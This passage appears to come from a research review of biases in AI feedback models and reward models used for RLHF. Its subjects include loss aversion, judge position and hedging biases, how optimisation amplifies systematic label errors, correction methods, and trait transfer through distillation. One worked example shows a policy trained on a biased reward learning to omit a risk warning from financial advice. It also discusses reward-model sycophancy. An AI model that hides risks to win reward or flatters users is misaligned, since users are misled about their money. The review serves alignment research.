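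The difference may have causes other than wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues sorted existing principles into positive and negative ones instead of writing each principle both ways, so the two groups also differ in content. Negative principles tend to be about caution, and principles about caution were among the least successful. "Medical Advisory Caution" and "No Financial Advice" each matched people's choices only 51.3 percent of the time. The choice of evaluator may also contribute. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, contradicted itself in 24 percent of Hwang's pairs, so models of this size may apply negative instructions less reliably. A larger feedback model might show a smaller difference.

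The pattern reversed when the researchers trained models on the resulting labels. They compared a model trained with 58 of Anthropic's principles against an untrained baseline, again using Llama 3 8B as the judge. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were worded positively. The training conversations all came from a harmlessness dataset, which probably explains part of this result. Such conversations offer many chances to learn to avoid aggression but few to learn to benefit humanity.

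As with Hwang's pairs, none of this concerns gains and losses. But it shows that the preference labels depend on the principle's wording as well as on the model that applies it. Researchers who vary a principle to find the source of cautious labels should therefore include its opposite form.

### Faults peculiar to judging

Human choice biases concern how people value outcomes. Models that judge answers also have biases that depend only on how the answers look or where they appear in the prompt. Such a bias can be mistaken for a choice bias. For example, a model choosing between gambles may prefer whichever is listed first.

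Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured twelve biases in six models from 2024. They changed one irrelevant feature of a comparison and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. When they reordered the answers, Claude 3.5 kept its verdict in 83 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 78 percent and ChatGPT in 57 percent. With no change, these models repeated their verdicts at least 90 percent of the time. Lengthening an answer without improving it had less effect, and verdicts stayed the same in 88 to 98 percent of cases. Most of the models also favoured their own answers. GPT-4o scored its own answers 8 percent higher than other models did, although ChatGPT scored its own 17 percent lower.

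Emotional tone had a larger effect than length. When Ye and colleagues rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, the judges kept their original verdict in only 65 to 80 percent of cases. The judges usually preferred the unemotional version, and a fearful tone affected them most. A judge could therefore prefer a calmer reply to one that warns anxiously about a loss, even if the judge has no bias about losses.

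Position has the most influence when the answers are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, analysed more than 150,000 verdicts by 15 judges and found that the size of the position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers, but only weakly on their length. This complicates tests for choice biases, because a good test uses two answers that differ only in their treatment of risk, and position bias should be strongest for such pairs.

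Developers can also overcorrect these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the correct solution. An older model preferred the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, penalised length and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

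The same reward models penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. They also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. In financial advice, an honest description of a risky investment usually contains words like "may" and "could", which a description of a savings account doesn't need. A reward model that penalises hedging would therefore favour the savings account, and a researcher could easily mistake this for loss aversion.

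### Predicting what people would choose

A feedback model that is asked to predict what people prefer could reproduce their biases in its labels, but only if its predictions are accurate. The main evidence suggests that models' predictions leave out many of these biases.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. They used 9,831 problems from a dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. The table compares the models' predictions with the option that has the highest expected value and with people's actual choices.

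| Predictions by | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, at once | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. With step-by-step reasoning, the models predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff, which people often don't. These predictions still tracked people's choices somewhat better than the immediate ones, but they were all-or-nothing, whereas people often split between the two options. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers became less rational and closer to those of the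 human participants.

Immediate predictions did not reliably reproduce human biases either. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. In the best-fitting theory, the model sometimes used the stated probabilities and sometimes ignored them, treating a remote outcome like a likely one. Ignoring probabilities is a much cruder distortion than the human weighting curve.

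These results do not isolate loss aversion. A low correlation with expected value can come from loss aversion, probability weighting, curvature or plain inconsistency, and Liu and colleagues did not report a λ for the models' predictions. Their models date from 2024, but there is little reason to expect the mistake to have gone away by itself, because many newer models have a λ near 1 in their own choices and reason more.

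In another experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices. They read about a person who had picked one set of sweets over others and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. This agreement is compatible with the models assuming that people are rational, because psychologists have found that people make the same assumption when they interpret others' behaviour. Someone who checks a feedback model's predictions by eye may therefore find wrong predictions convincing, so comparing them with recorded choices is a safer test.

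Predicting which gamble a person will take is a different task from predicting which reply they will prefer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's ratings of a chatbot may reflect what they expect of it rather than what they would do themselves. If so, a feedback model that treats raters as rational might predict their ratings well for the wrong reason. The gambling experiments cannot settle this, because nobody in them rated a reply.

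### Two pieces of financial advice

A single comparison can show what loss aversion would look like in a preference label. Suppose a user with 1,000 dollars to spare for a year asks a chatbot where to put it. Reply A recommends a savings product that will gain 40 dollars for certain. Reply B recommends a fund with an even chance of gaining 140 dollars or losing 60. The fund's expected gain is also 40 dollars (0.5 × 140 − 0.5 × 60).

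A feedback model that gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, with no other distortion, would value the fund at 0.5 × 140 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 60, or 2.5 dollars, and would clearly prefer reply A. But a feedback model that dislikes uncertainty of any kind would also prefer reply A, so this one label is not enough to identify the reason.

Adding 60 dollars to every outcome helps separate the two. The savings product now gains 100 dollars for certain, and the fund has an even chance of gaining 200 dollars or nothing. The expected gains are still equal and the fund is as uncertain as before, but nobody can lose money. The table shows what four kinds of feedback model would prefer.

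| Feedback model | Fund can lose 60 dollars | Fund cannot lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected value | No preference | No preference |
| Loss averse, but not otherwise averse to risk | Reply A | No preference |
| Averse to risk, but not to losses in particular | Reply A | Reply A |
| Dislikes replies that mention a loss | Reply A | No preference |

The loss-averse model still looks the same as the one that reacts to the word "loss", but a researcher could tell them apart by having both replies mention the loss. Reply A might say that the savings product gives up the chance of gaining 140 dollars to avoid the risk of losing 60. Only reply B would expose the user to the loss, so if the preference for reply A disappears, the wording was probably the cause.

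The judging faults described above also need controls. The replies should be equally long, calm and confident, and each should come first half the time. The user's circumstances matter too, because preferring savings to a fund that can fall is good judgment when the money is for next month's rent. A feedback model with a principle about honesty might instead reward reply B for disclosing the loss, which would hide any loss aversion.

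Suppose the feedback model prefers reply A by 60 to 40 when the fund can lose money and by 55 to 45 when it can't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these preferences imply reward gaps of 0.41 and 0.20. The possible loss would then account for about half of the preference for reply A. The rest would come from a general dislike of risk or something else the two comparisons share.

None of the studies discussed so far measured loss aversion in preference labels. Zhang and colleagues came close with their paired requests for advice, but their models wrote the recommendations rather than judging them. Marks and Vollberg also came close in their second experiment, where models rated how it would feel if a stock they owned rose or fell. When the models rated each price move separately, gains again counted for more than equal losses in every simulated participant. The difference disappeared when the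 models could see their earlier ratings or rated all the price moves together. The models gave these ratings in the first person, so the experiment measured neither a judgment of someone else's advice nor a prediction of how a user would feel.

The ratings do not lead to an obvious prediction about labels either. In the experiment with gambles, Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50, large losses at about −26 and small gains at about +38. A sure gain of 2 pounds has the same expected value as an even chance of winning 10 or losing 6, but averaging the ratings gives the gamble about +12, far below the sure gain's +38. The model would favour the safe option, although it rates gains more strongly than losses, because it rates a small gain almost as highly as a large one. But such ratings did not reliably predict even the choices of the models that gave them, so using them to predict another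 kind of judgment would be riskier still.

### Asking the judge more than once

Developers can reduce several of these faults without retraining the feedback model. The simplest method is to ask which reply is better and, in a separate prompt, which is worse, then average the results. Suppose the model gives a 70 percent chance that reply A is better and a 60 percent chance that it is worse. The second answer implies a 40 percent chance that A is better, so the label is the average, 55 percent, a near-tie that fairly summarizes the conflicting answers. Averaging over both orders of the replies reduces position bias in the same way. Asking both questions in both orders takes four queries per label instead of one.

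A good average over the two forms can hide a large gap between them, and averaging does not make the feedback model itself more consistent. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, found this in related work on the fairness of models' answers about demographic groups. They compared wordings such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A". Existing methods for reducing bias improved the average over the wordings but often left the difference between them, so the researchers developed a method that encouraged consistency directly. A developer who asks in both forms should therefore record the disagreements as well as the average, and could send pairs with large disagreements to human annotators.

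A feedback model can answer consistently when asked which reply is better and which is worse, and still be biased. A loss-averse model would rate the savings advice above the fund advice under both questions, whatever the order of the replies. Asking both questions therefore detects faults caused by the form of the question, but detecting loss aversion requires changing the outcomes, for example by adding 60 dollars to each.

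To reduce the effect of gain and loss wording in the user's question, a developer could have the feedback model restate the odds and amounts in a standard form before it compares the replies. A similar step greatly reduced the effect of wording on recommendations in Zhang's experiment, but none of these studies tried it on judges. Ye and colleagues recommend adding protective instructions to the prompt and using a second prompt to check the material for bias before judging. With such a check, GPT-4 Turbo detected some faults almost every time, but faulty reasoning in only about half of the cases. Developers should test protective instructions before relying on them, because a warning about prospect theory made some models' answers less rational in experiments by Bini and colleagues.

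Fein and colleagues correct the reward model instead. They take pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as hedging, and average the difference in the reward model's internal activations between the two versions. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the feature. They subtract the part of every activation that lies along this direction before the model computes its score. Removing the direction for hedging reduced the penalty on hedged answers and left average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1 percent. The method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with their correct ones.

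If a reward model represents the mere mention of a loss separately from the harm the loss would do to the user, a developer could correct loss aversion by removing the first and keeping the second. If the two share a direction in the model's activations, removing it would also stop the model from penalizing advice that puts the user's rent at risk.

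## Random and systematic errors in preference labels

A set of preference labels can contain many random mistakes and still rank two answers correctly. But a consistent bias toward one answer can reverse the ranking, and collecting more labels does not correct this. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

### One comparison with two kinds of error

Suppose a user asks how to invest some savings. Answer A recommends a fund and mentions that it could lose money. Answer B recommends a savings account and mentions no loss. A's true reward for this user is 0.5 higher than B's, so under the Bradley–Terry model A should win σ(0.5), or 62 percent, of comparisons.

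If 20 percent of the labels flip at random, A keeps most of its wins and gains some that should have gone to B:

0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.57

A is still ahead. Flipping a share f of the labels at random multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2f, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The smaller lead takes more labels to detect. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error falls below A's lead after about 60 labels without the flips and about 175 with them.

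Now suppose that no labels flip, but the feedback model subtracts 1 from the reward of any answer that mentions a loss. If A mentions a loss and B doesn't, the gap of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and A wins 38 percent of comparisons. A has a 13 percent chance of winning a majority of ten labels, but less than a 1 percent chance with 100, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. The penalty affects only pairs in which one answer mentions a loss and the other doesn't, because it cancels out when both do.

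*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves a related result for a student model that learns to match a biased teacher's predictions. For one class of models, the student's error stays above a fixed level however large the sample. The experiments used synthetic data and image classification, not preference labels. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher predict the student's remaining errors on examples with known answers, which requires some answers the developer can trust.

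Random mistakes can also be harmful. If 20 percent of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80 percent of the time. A true reward gap of 3 then looks like a gap of 1.2, and the reward model underestimates how bad the worst answers are. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that annotators in its experiments mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most of the games, but considerably worsened performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

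### What optimisation adds

The policy's training objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun give in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(k × fitted gap).

The fitted gap is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The strength of optimisation, k, equals 1/τ, where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. The table shows the formula's results at k = 5 for a policy that gave A and B equally often before training.

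| Labels | A wins | Fitted gap | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | +0.50 | 12 | 92% |
| 20% flipped at random | 57% | +0.30 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 1 subtracted for mentioning a loss | 38% | −0.50 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Both errors | 43% | −0.30 | 0.23 | 19% |

Random flips in the labels weaken the effect of the bias as well as the effect of real quality. A set of labels with fewer random flips can therefore do more harm than one with many, if both contain the same bias.

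A developer can make up for the random flips in this example by optimising harder. Raising k from 5 to about 8.4 restores the factor of 12. With the biased labels, the same change lowers the factor from 0.08 to about 0.015. If the developer doesn't raise k, random errors may still change which answer the policy usually gives. Suppose the policy gave B six times as often as A before training. Training on accurate labels would make A about twice as common as B, but training on the randomly flipped labels would leave B more common.

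Optimisation also magnifies biases that are hard to notice in the labels. If two answers are equally good and the feedback model prefers the cautious one 60 to 40, the odds in favour of the cautious answer are 1.5. Training at k = 5 multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises its share from 50 to 88 percent. Real training only approximates the exact optimum assumed here, so the effect in practice could be smaller.

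The policy can also give answers that were not in the comparison, such as recommending the fund without mentioning the possible loss. If the warning adds 0.3 to the answer's true reward, omitting it lowers the reward by 0.3 but avoids the penalty of 1. The net gain of 0.7 multiplies the odds of omitting the warning by about 33. A feedback model that penalises the mention of losses could therefore train a policy to hide risks. Penalising the risk itself would not reward the omission, provided the feedback model has the information that the fund can fall.

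### Why AI labels tend to have less noise and more bias

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Annotators get tired, misread answers and disagree with one another, but many of these mistakes cancel out in a large dataset. A single feedback model applies the same biases to every pair. For example, GPT-5-mini rarely changed its answer when Hwang and colleagues repeated a prompt, but gave inconsistent answers more often when they reversed the question.

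The difference between random and systematic errors matters more because AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026 and that of an AI label at less than a cent. A budget of 1,000 dollars buys at most 1,000 human labels or at least 100,000 AI labels. The larger dataset cuts the random error of an average by a factor of ten but does not reduce any bias the labels share.

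Some systematic errors are easy to turn into random ones. Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 the same pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest picked the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest in 56 percent. If the order is randomized, choosing by position is equivalent to choosing at random, so doing it in 18 percent of cases does about as much damage as flipping 9 percent of the labels. No similar fix works for loss aversion, because a developer can't randomize which answer exposes the user to a loss.

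The rule of thumb may also understate the bias in human labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes how researchers checked human labels in a dataset from Anthropic. They estimated which labels did most to make a reward model favour long answers. Annotators, including some of the researchers, then judged the 100 most suspicious pairs again without seeing the original labels. They found 47 wrong labels, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The same test for sycophancy found 55 wrong labels, compared with 33 in the random sample. Human labels thus contain systematic errors too, and Lambert gives no measurements of how much larger the systematic errors in AI labels are.

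Labels with very little noise can also cause problems. If a feedback model always prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best with an infinitely large reward gap, because its predicted probability stays below 1 for any finite gap. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that nearly certain preferences can make direct preference optimisation overfit the labels and ignore the KL penalty.

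### Panels of judges that share a bias

Using several feedback models does not correct a bias they all share. Suppose nine models all subtract 1 for mentioning a loss, and their other errors are independent. Averaging their probabilities leaves A's chance of winning at 38 percent, and a majority vote lowers it to 22 percent. With nine unbiased models, the same vote would raise A's chance from 62 to 78 percent. In both cases, voting reduces random error and so moves the verdict towards whatever the models have in common.

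Statisticians describe the overlap by the effective number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on a classification task, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of all items, so the models seem to share a bias towards that answer.

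*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models judging preferences provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict counted as only three or four independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the errors the models shared.

Correlated errors can have causes other than a shared bias, since some items are hard for every judge and the reference label is sometimes wrong. Neither study tests attitudes to losses. But AI models may share a bias about risk. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, eight of the nine models usually chose a sure option over a gamble with the same expected value. If these models prefer safe advice for the same reason, a panel of them would not correct the preference.

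### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A developer with some human labels might add them to the AI labels. In the worked example, if 20 percent of the labels came from unbiased humans and 80 percent from the biased AI, A would win 43 percent of comparisons, so the options would still be ranked in the wrong order. Human labels would have to make up half of the dataset for A to reach 50 percent.

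Xia and colleagues use the human labels to measure the bias instead. If people and the feedback model label the same sample of pairs, and A wins 62 percent of the human comparisons and 38 percent of the AI ones, the 24-point difference estimates the bias. The developer can add it to A's win rate in the much larger set of AI labels. They apply the same idea to the training loss. On the shared sample, they compute how much higher or lower the loss is with AI labels than with human labels, then subtract that difference from the loss on the AI-labelled data. If the human-labelled answers came from another model, they also reweight those answers. According to their error bound, the number of human labels needed is roughly proportional to how often the feedback model disagrees with people.

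Their experiments, however, tested random errors rather than a systematic bias. To simulate biased AI labels, the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a small model trained on this mixture without the correction still beat its untrained version 84 percent of the time. The figure was 93 percent with the correction and 96 percent with accurate labels throughout. Training can thus withstand random errors well, even when roughly a third of the labels are wrong. How much the correction would help against a consistent penalty for losses is an open question.

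The method treats human labels as the truth. If the annotators are loss averse and the feedback model is not, the correction would add loss aversion to the labels.

### Inferring rewards from a biased chooser

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how the labeller chooses. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far an inferred reward can be from the true reward when such an assumption is wrong. They studied people's actions, such as steering a vehicle, rather than preference labels, but the mathematics of inferring a reward is similar.

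Their discouraging first result is that, for any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In one example, a person with one particular set of values strongly favours a tiny range of actions, and the only recorded action falls within it. Because the range is so narrow, the assumed and actual behaviour almost always match, but that one action implies very different values under the two. Such a case is unlikely to arise unless someone designs it.

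The second result rules out these cases by assuming a smoothness condition, which roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, measured as a KL divergence. The penalty for mentioning a loss follows this pattern. Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 lowers the KL divergence between the biased and unbiased choices from about 0.12 to 0.0012, and the squared error in the reward gap from 1 to 0.01.

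A small error in the reward can still have a large effect on the policy, because optimisation multiplies it. A penalty of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 0.61 at k = 5 and by 0.14 at k = 20. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only errors in the reward. Their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including one with data from ten people, showed no sign that small modelling errors cause large reward errors. They simulated short-sightedness, false beliefs about how the world responds, and inexperience, but not loss aversion.

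Biased choices can be more informative than rational ones if the observer knows the form of the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who wants to merge into another lane. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they value speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they value speed, so only the short-sighted driver's behavior reveals the preference. Random error can be informative for a similar reason. A judge who never errs always picks the better answer, however small the difference. A noisy judge might pick it 62 percent of the time when the difference is small and 95 percent when it is large, so the rate indicates the size of the difference.

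Chan and colleagues tested eight biases in simulated decision problems where they knew the true reward. At some strength, seven of the biases allowed more accurate inference of the reward than rational behaviour did. The exception was the bias based on prospect theory, which compressed large rewards and gave losses a separate weight, so the result may not extend to loss aversion. When the researchers wrongly assumed that a biased chooser was merely noisy, the inference could be worse than if they had ignored the choices. Knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough to infer the reward much more accurately.

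In the worked example, the biased labels imply a gap of −0.5. A developer who knows that the feedback model penalises mentions of losses can add back an estimate of the penalty. A rough estimate can be enough, because any value above 0.5 restores the correct order. The estimate has to come from evidence other than the labels, because a labeller with a real preference for answers that don't mention losses would produce the same labels.

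### Prospect theory inside the training loss

Prospect theory can also enter training through the formula that turns labels into updates, even when the labels contain no bias. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed such a method and named it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. For each answer, r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. The method compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the policy has moved overall, and assigns the answer a value:

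- good answer: λ_D · σ(b(r − z₀))
- bad answer: λ_U · σ(b(z₀ − r))

Training maximises the average value by making good answers more probable and bad ones less so. The setting b controls how quickly the value levels off. The S-shaped function σ replaces the 1992 power function, which made training unstable, but σ also flattens out for large gains and losses. The researchers left out probability weighting because people reading an answer do not see the probabilities of the alternatives.

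The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the human λ, but they do not reproduce human loss aversion, in which a λ of 2.25 gives losses more weight than gains. Both are 1 by default, so good and bad examples count equally. When a dataset contains more of one kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, but they suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding harm matters most.

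One experiment varied the weights on a balanced dataset. The table shows the resulting scores on school mathematics and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight of a bad example relative to a good one | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both tests, and the ratio closest to the human one had by far the lowest reasoning score. The results come from one model and one dataset, and neither test measures the quality of advice about risk.

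KTO also assigns its weights differently from prospect theory, which applies λ to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weight depends on the answer's label, so a good answer keeps the weight λ_D even when r is below z₀. A "loss" in KTO is a fall in an answer's probability relative to the reference point, not a loss of money. A policy trained with KTO therefore has no particular reason to refuse favourable bets, even if its developer sets λ_U well above λ_D.

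KTO offers some protection against random errors. Its updates shrink towards zero for answers far from the reference point, so an answer labelled good has little influence once the policy assigns it a very low probability. Such an answer may be mislabelled, but it may also be correctly labelled and hard to learn. KTO probably wouldn't protect against a consistent penalty for mentioning losses, because the policy can easily learn that pattern, and its probabilities would then agree with the biased labels.

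## Experiments on biases passing into reward models and trained policies

According to the formulas, a consistent bias in the labels should become stronger in the trained policy. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this with real models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They deliberately biased a set of labels, trained a policy on them in the ordinary way, and then tried to prevent the damage by changing the rationality parameter, β.

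### Labels that favour the biased answer

The questions came from the benchmark of managerial vignettes that Kraishan also used. Horter and colleagues dropped the vignettes about stereotyping, which left 29 biases, including framing and loss aversion. For each vignette, they kept only the options that the benchmark scored as most and least biased. They labelled each pair four times, three times in favour of the biased option and once in favour of the unbiased one, to simulate annotators who usually, but not always, fall for a bias.

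The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model's scores, starting both from Mistral 7B. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Before this training, the model chose the unbiased option in 42.4 percent of its answers to 2,900 test vignettes. Afterwards it did so in less than 2 percent, although only 75 percent of the labels had favoured the biased option.

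In the Bradley–Terry formula, β multiplies the reward gap, and developers usually set it to 1 for every label. Horter and colleagues gave each label its own value instead:

β = σ(30 · (0.4 − D)).

Here D is the probability that the label reflects a bias, as estimated by an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The model compared the two answers in both orders and picked the more biased one. A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. With this change, the policy chose the unbiased option 67.6 percent of the time. The table shows the share of unbiased answers for other mixtures of labels.

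| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β = 1 for every label | β set label by label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random number for each question | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The method also worked with Qwen3 8B, though less well. That model's share of unbiased answers rose from 45.8 percent before training to 60.0 percent after.

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Overall, it correctly identified the more biased answer in 82.2 percent of pairs. Its accuracy was above 85 percent for 21 types of bias, and on each of these the method raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On the four types where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. To help the judge, the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types on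 which it tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed its verdicts on those types.

Horter and colleagues chart the results for each bias but do not discuss loss aversion or framing separately. The average of 67.6 percent does not indicate the result for either, because gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 points. For loss aversion, the benchmark's "unbiased" option also may not be the better choice, since Kraishan suspected that someone who maximises expected value would appear to have a reversed bias on those vignettes. The policy only had to answer A or B, so it is unknown whether it would have given biased advice in its own words.

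### What a lower β does to a biased label

A low β describes someone who chooses almost at random. Lowering β for a biased label therefore treats the label as noise, although a bias is not random. The effect depends on whether β is lowered for every label or only some.

If β is the same for all four labels on a pair and three of them favor the biased answer, the formula fits best when β times the reward gap equals ln 3, or about 1.10. The biased answer's reward is then 1.10 higher at β = 1 and 11 higher at β = 0.1, so lowering β widens the gap without reversing it. Horter and colleagues tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as well as a random value for each question, and every version did about as badly as ordinary training.

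If the judge assigns a β of 0.05 to each of the three biased labels and 0.95 to the unbiased one, the best-fitting reward gap is about 2.5 in favour of the unbiased answer. When the two rewards are equal, each label pulls on the gap in proportion to its β, so the biased labels together pull with a strength of 0.15, against 0.95 for the unbiased label. The unbiased answer gets the higher reward if the unbiased label's β is more than three times that of each biased label, or more than five times if there are five biased labels.

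The correction thus comes from the judge, which identifies the direction of the bias. A test on a smaller dataset of 205 questions about eight biases confirms this. When β depended on whether the chosen answer was biased, the policy gave the unbiased answer 54.6 percent of the time. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, it did so 9.4 percent of the time, because the labels for and against the bias lost the same amount of weight.

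Lowering β discards information instead of correcting it, so the method needs some labels that contradict the bias. If a feedback model always picked the cautious answer on a certain kind of question, there would be no such labels, and the cautious answer would get the higher reward however low β was. The judge may also flag a correct label, such as one that favours keeping next month's rent in a savings account. This could not happen in the experiment because the researchers counted the biased option as wrong in every vignette.

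Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the bias of an AI evaluator differently, as a term added to the true reward:

R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x).

The remedy is then to subtract an estimate of the bias, δ, which keeps the label's information about answer quality. This requires the developer to know roughly how large the bias is, whereas setting a β for each label requires only a guess about whether the bias is present.

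Either remedy could fail if the model used to detect the bias shares it. Horter and colleagues expect models to be better at recognising biases than at avoiding them, because training text contains many descriptions of biases. GPT-5.2, their judge for the smaller dataset, picked out the more biased answer in 98 percent of pairs. But those questions were multiple-choice tests of well-known fallacies, and slight overcaution in financial advice would be harder to spot.

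### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Whereas Horter and colleagues varied the labels, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the labels the same and varied the model that learned from them. They had already found a difference among ten public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Psychologists call these two kinds of value agency and communion.

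The word probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same difference, both before and after instruction tuning, so it probably began in pretraining. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "freedom" was relatively more probable for Llama and "love" for Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The public reward models could still have differed because of their training data. To rule this out, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the first copy and narrowed over the next few. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

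They then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The choice of collection made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. However, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models had an extra training term that preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

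This experiment shows that a reward model's scores reflect its base model as well as its labels. However, preferring freedom to love is not an error, and the study did not measure attitudes to losses or train a policy. The cross-tuning experiment likewise found that the base model influenced bias profiles more than the instruction data did. A policy could therefore learn caution from a reward model even if the feedback model's labels contained none. The hybrid dataset in *Constitutional AI* had over 300,000 comparisons, well above the 100,000 that sufficed in this study. But few comparisons in a general dataset concern money or risk, so a reward model may need far more data before the labels override its inherited attitude to losses.

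### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

Besides preference labels, one model can influence another through distillation, in which a student model trains directly on a teacher model's answers. Two studies from October 2026 show that a student can pick up a teacher's attitudes even from answers unrelated to those attitudes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B opinions by training them on American survey questions. Some copies learned mostly the answers typical of one group, such as Democrats, and others learned mostly those of an opposing group. Each of these teacher models answered 5,000 questions from sets of common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems, and three smaller models were then trained on the answers.

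The students came to agree more with their own teacher's group than the opposing teacher's students did. The difference was in the expected direction for all three kinds of task, all three students and all three ways of dividing the public (party, education and religion). The mathematics answers were free-form text, so the students cannot simply have learned to choose certain option numbers. The effect was weakest in the student built on Qwen3, which belongs to a different model family from the teacher.

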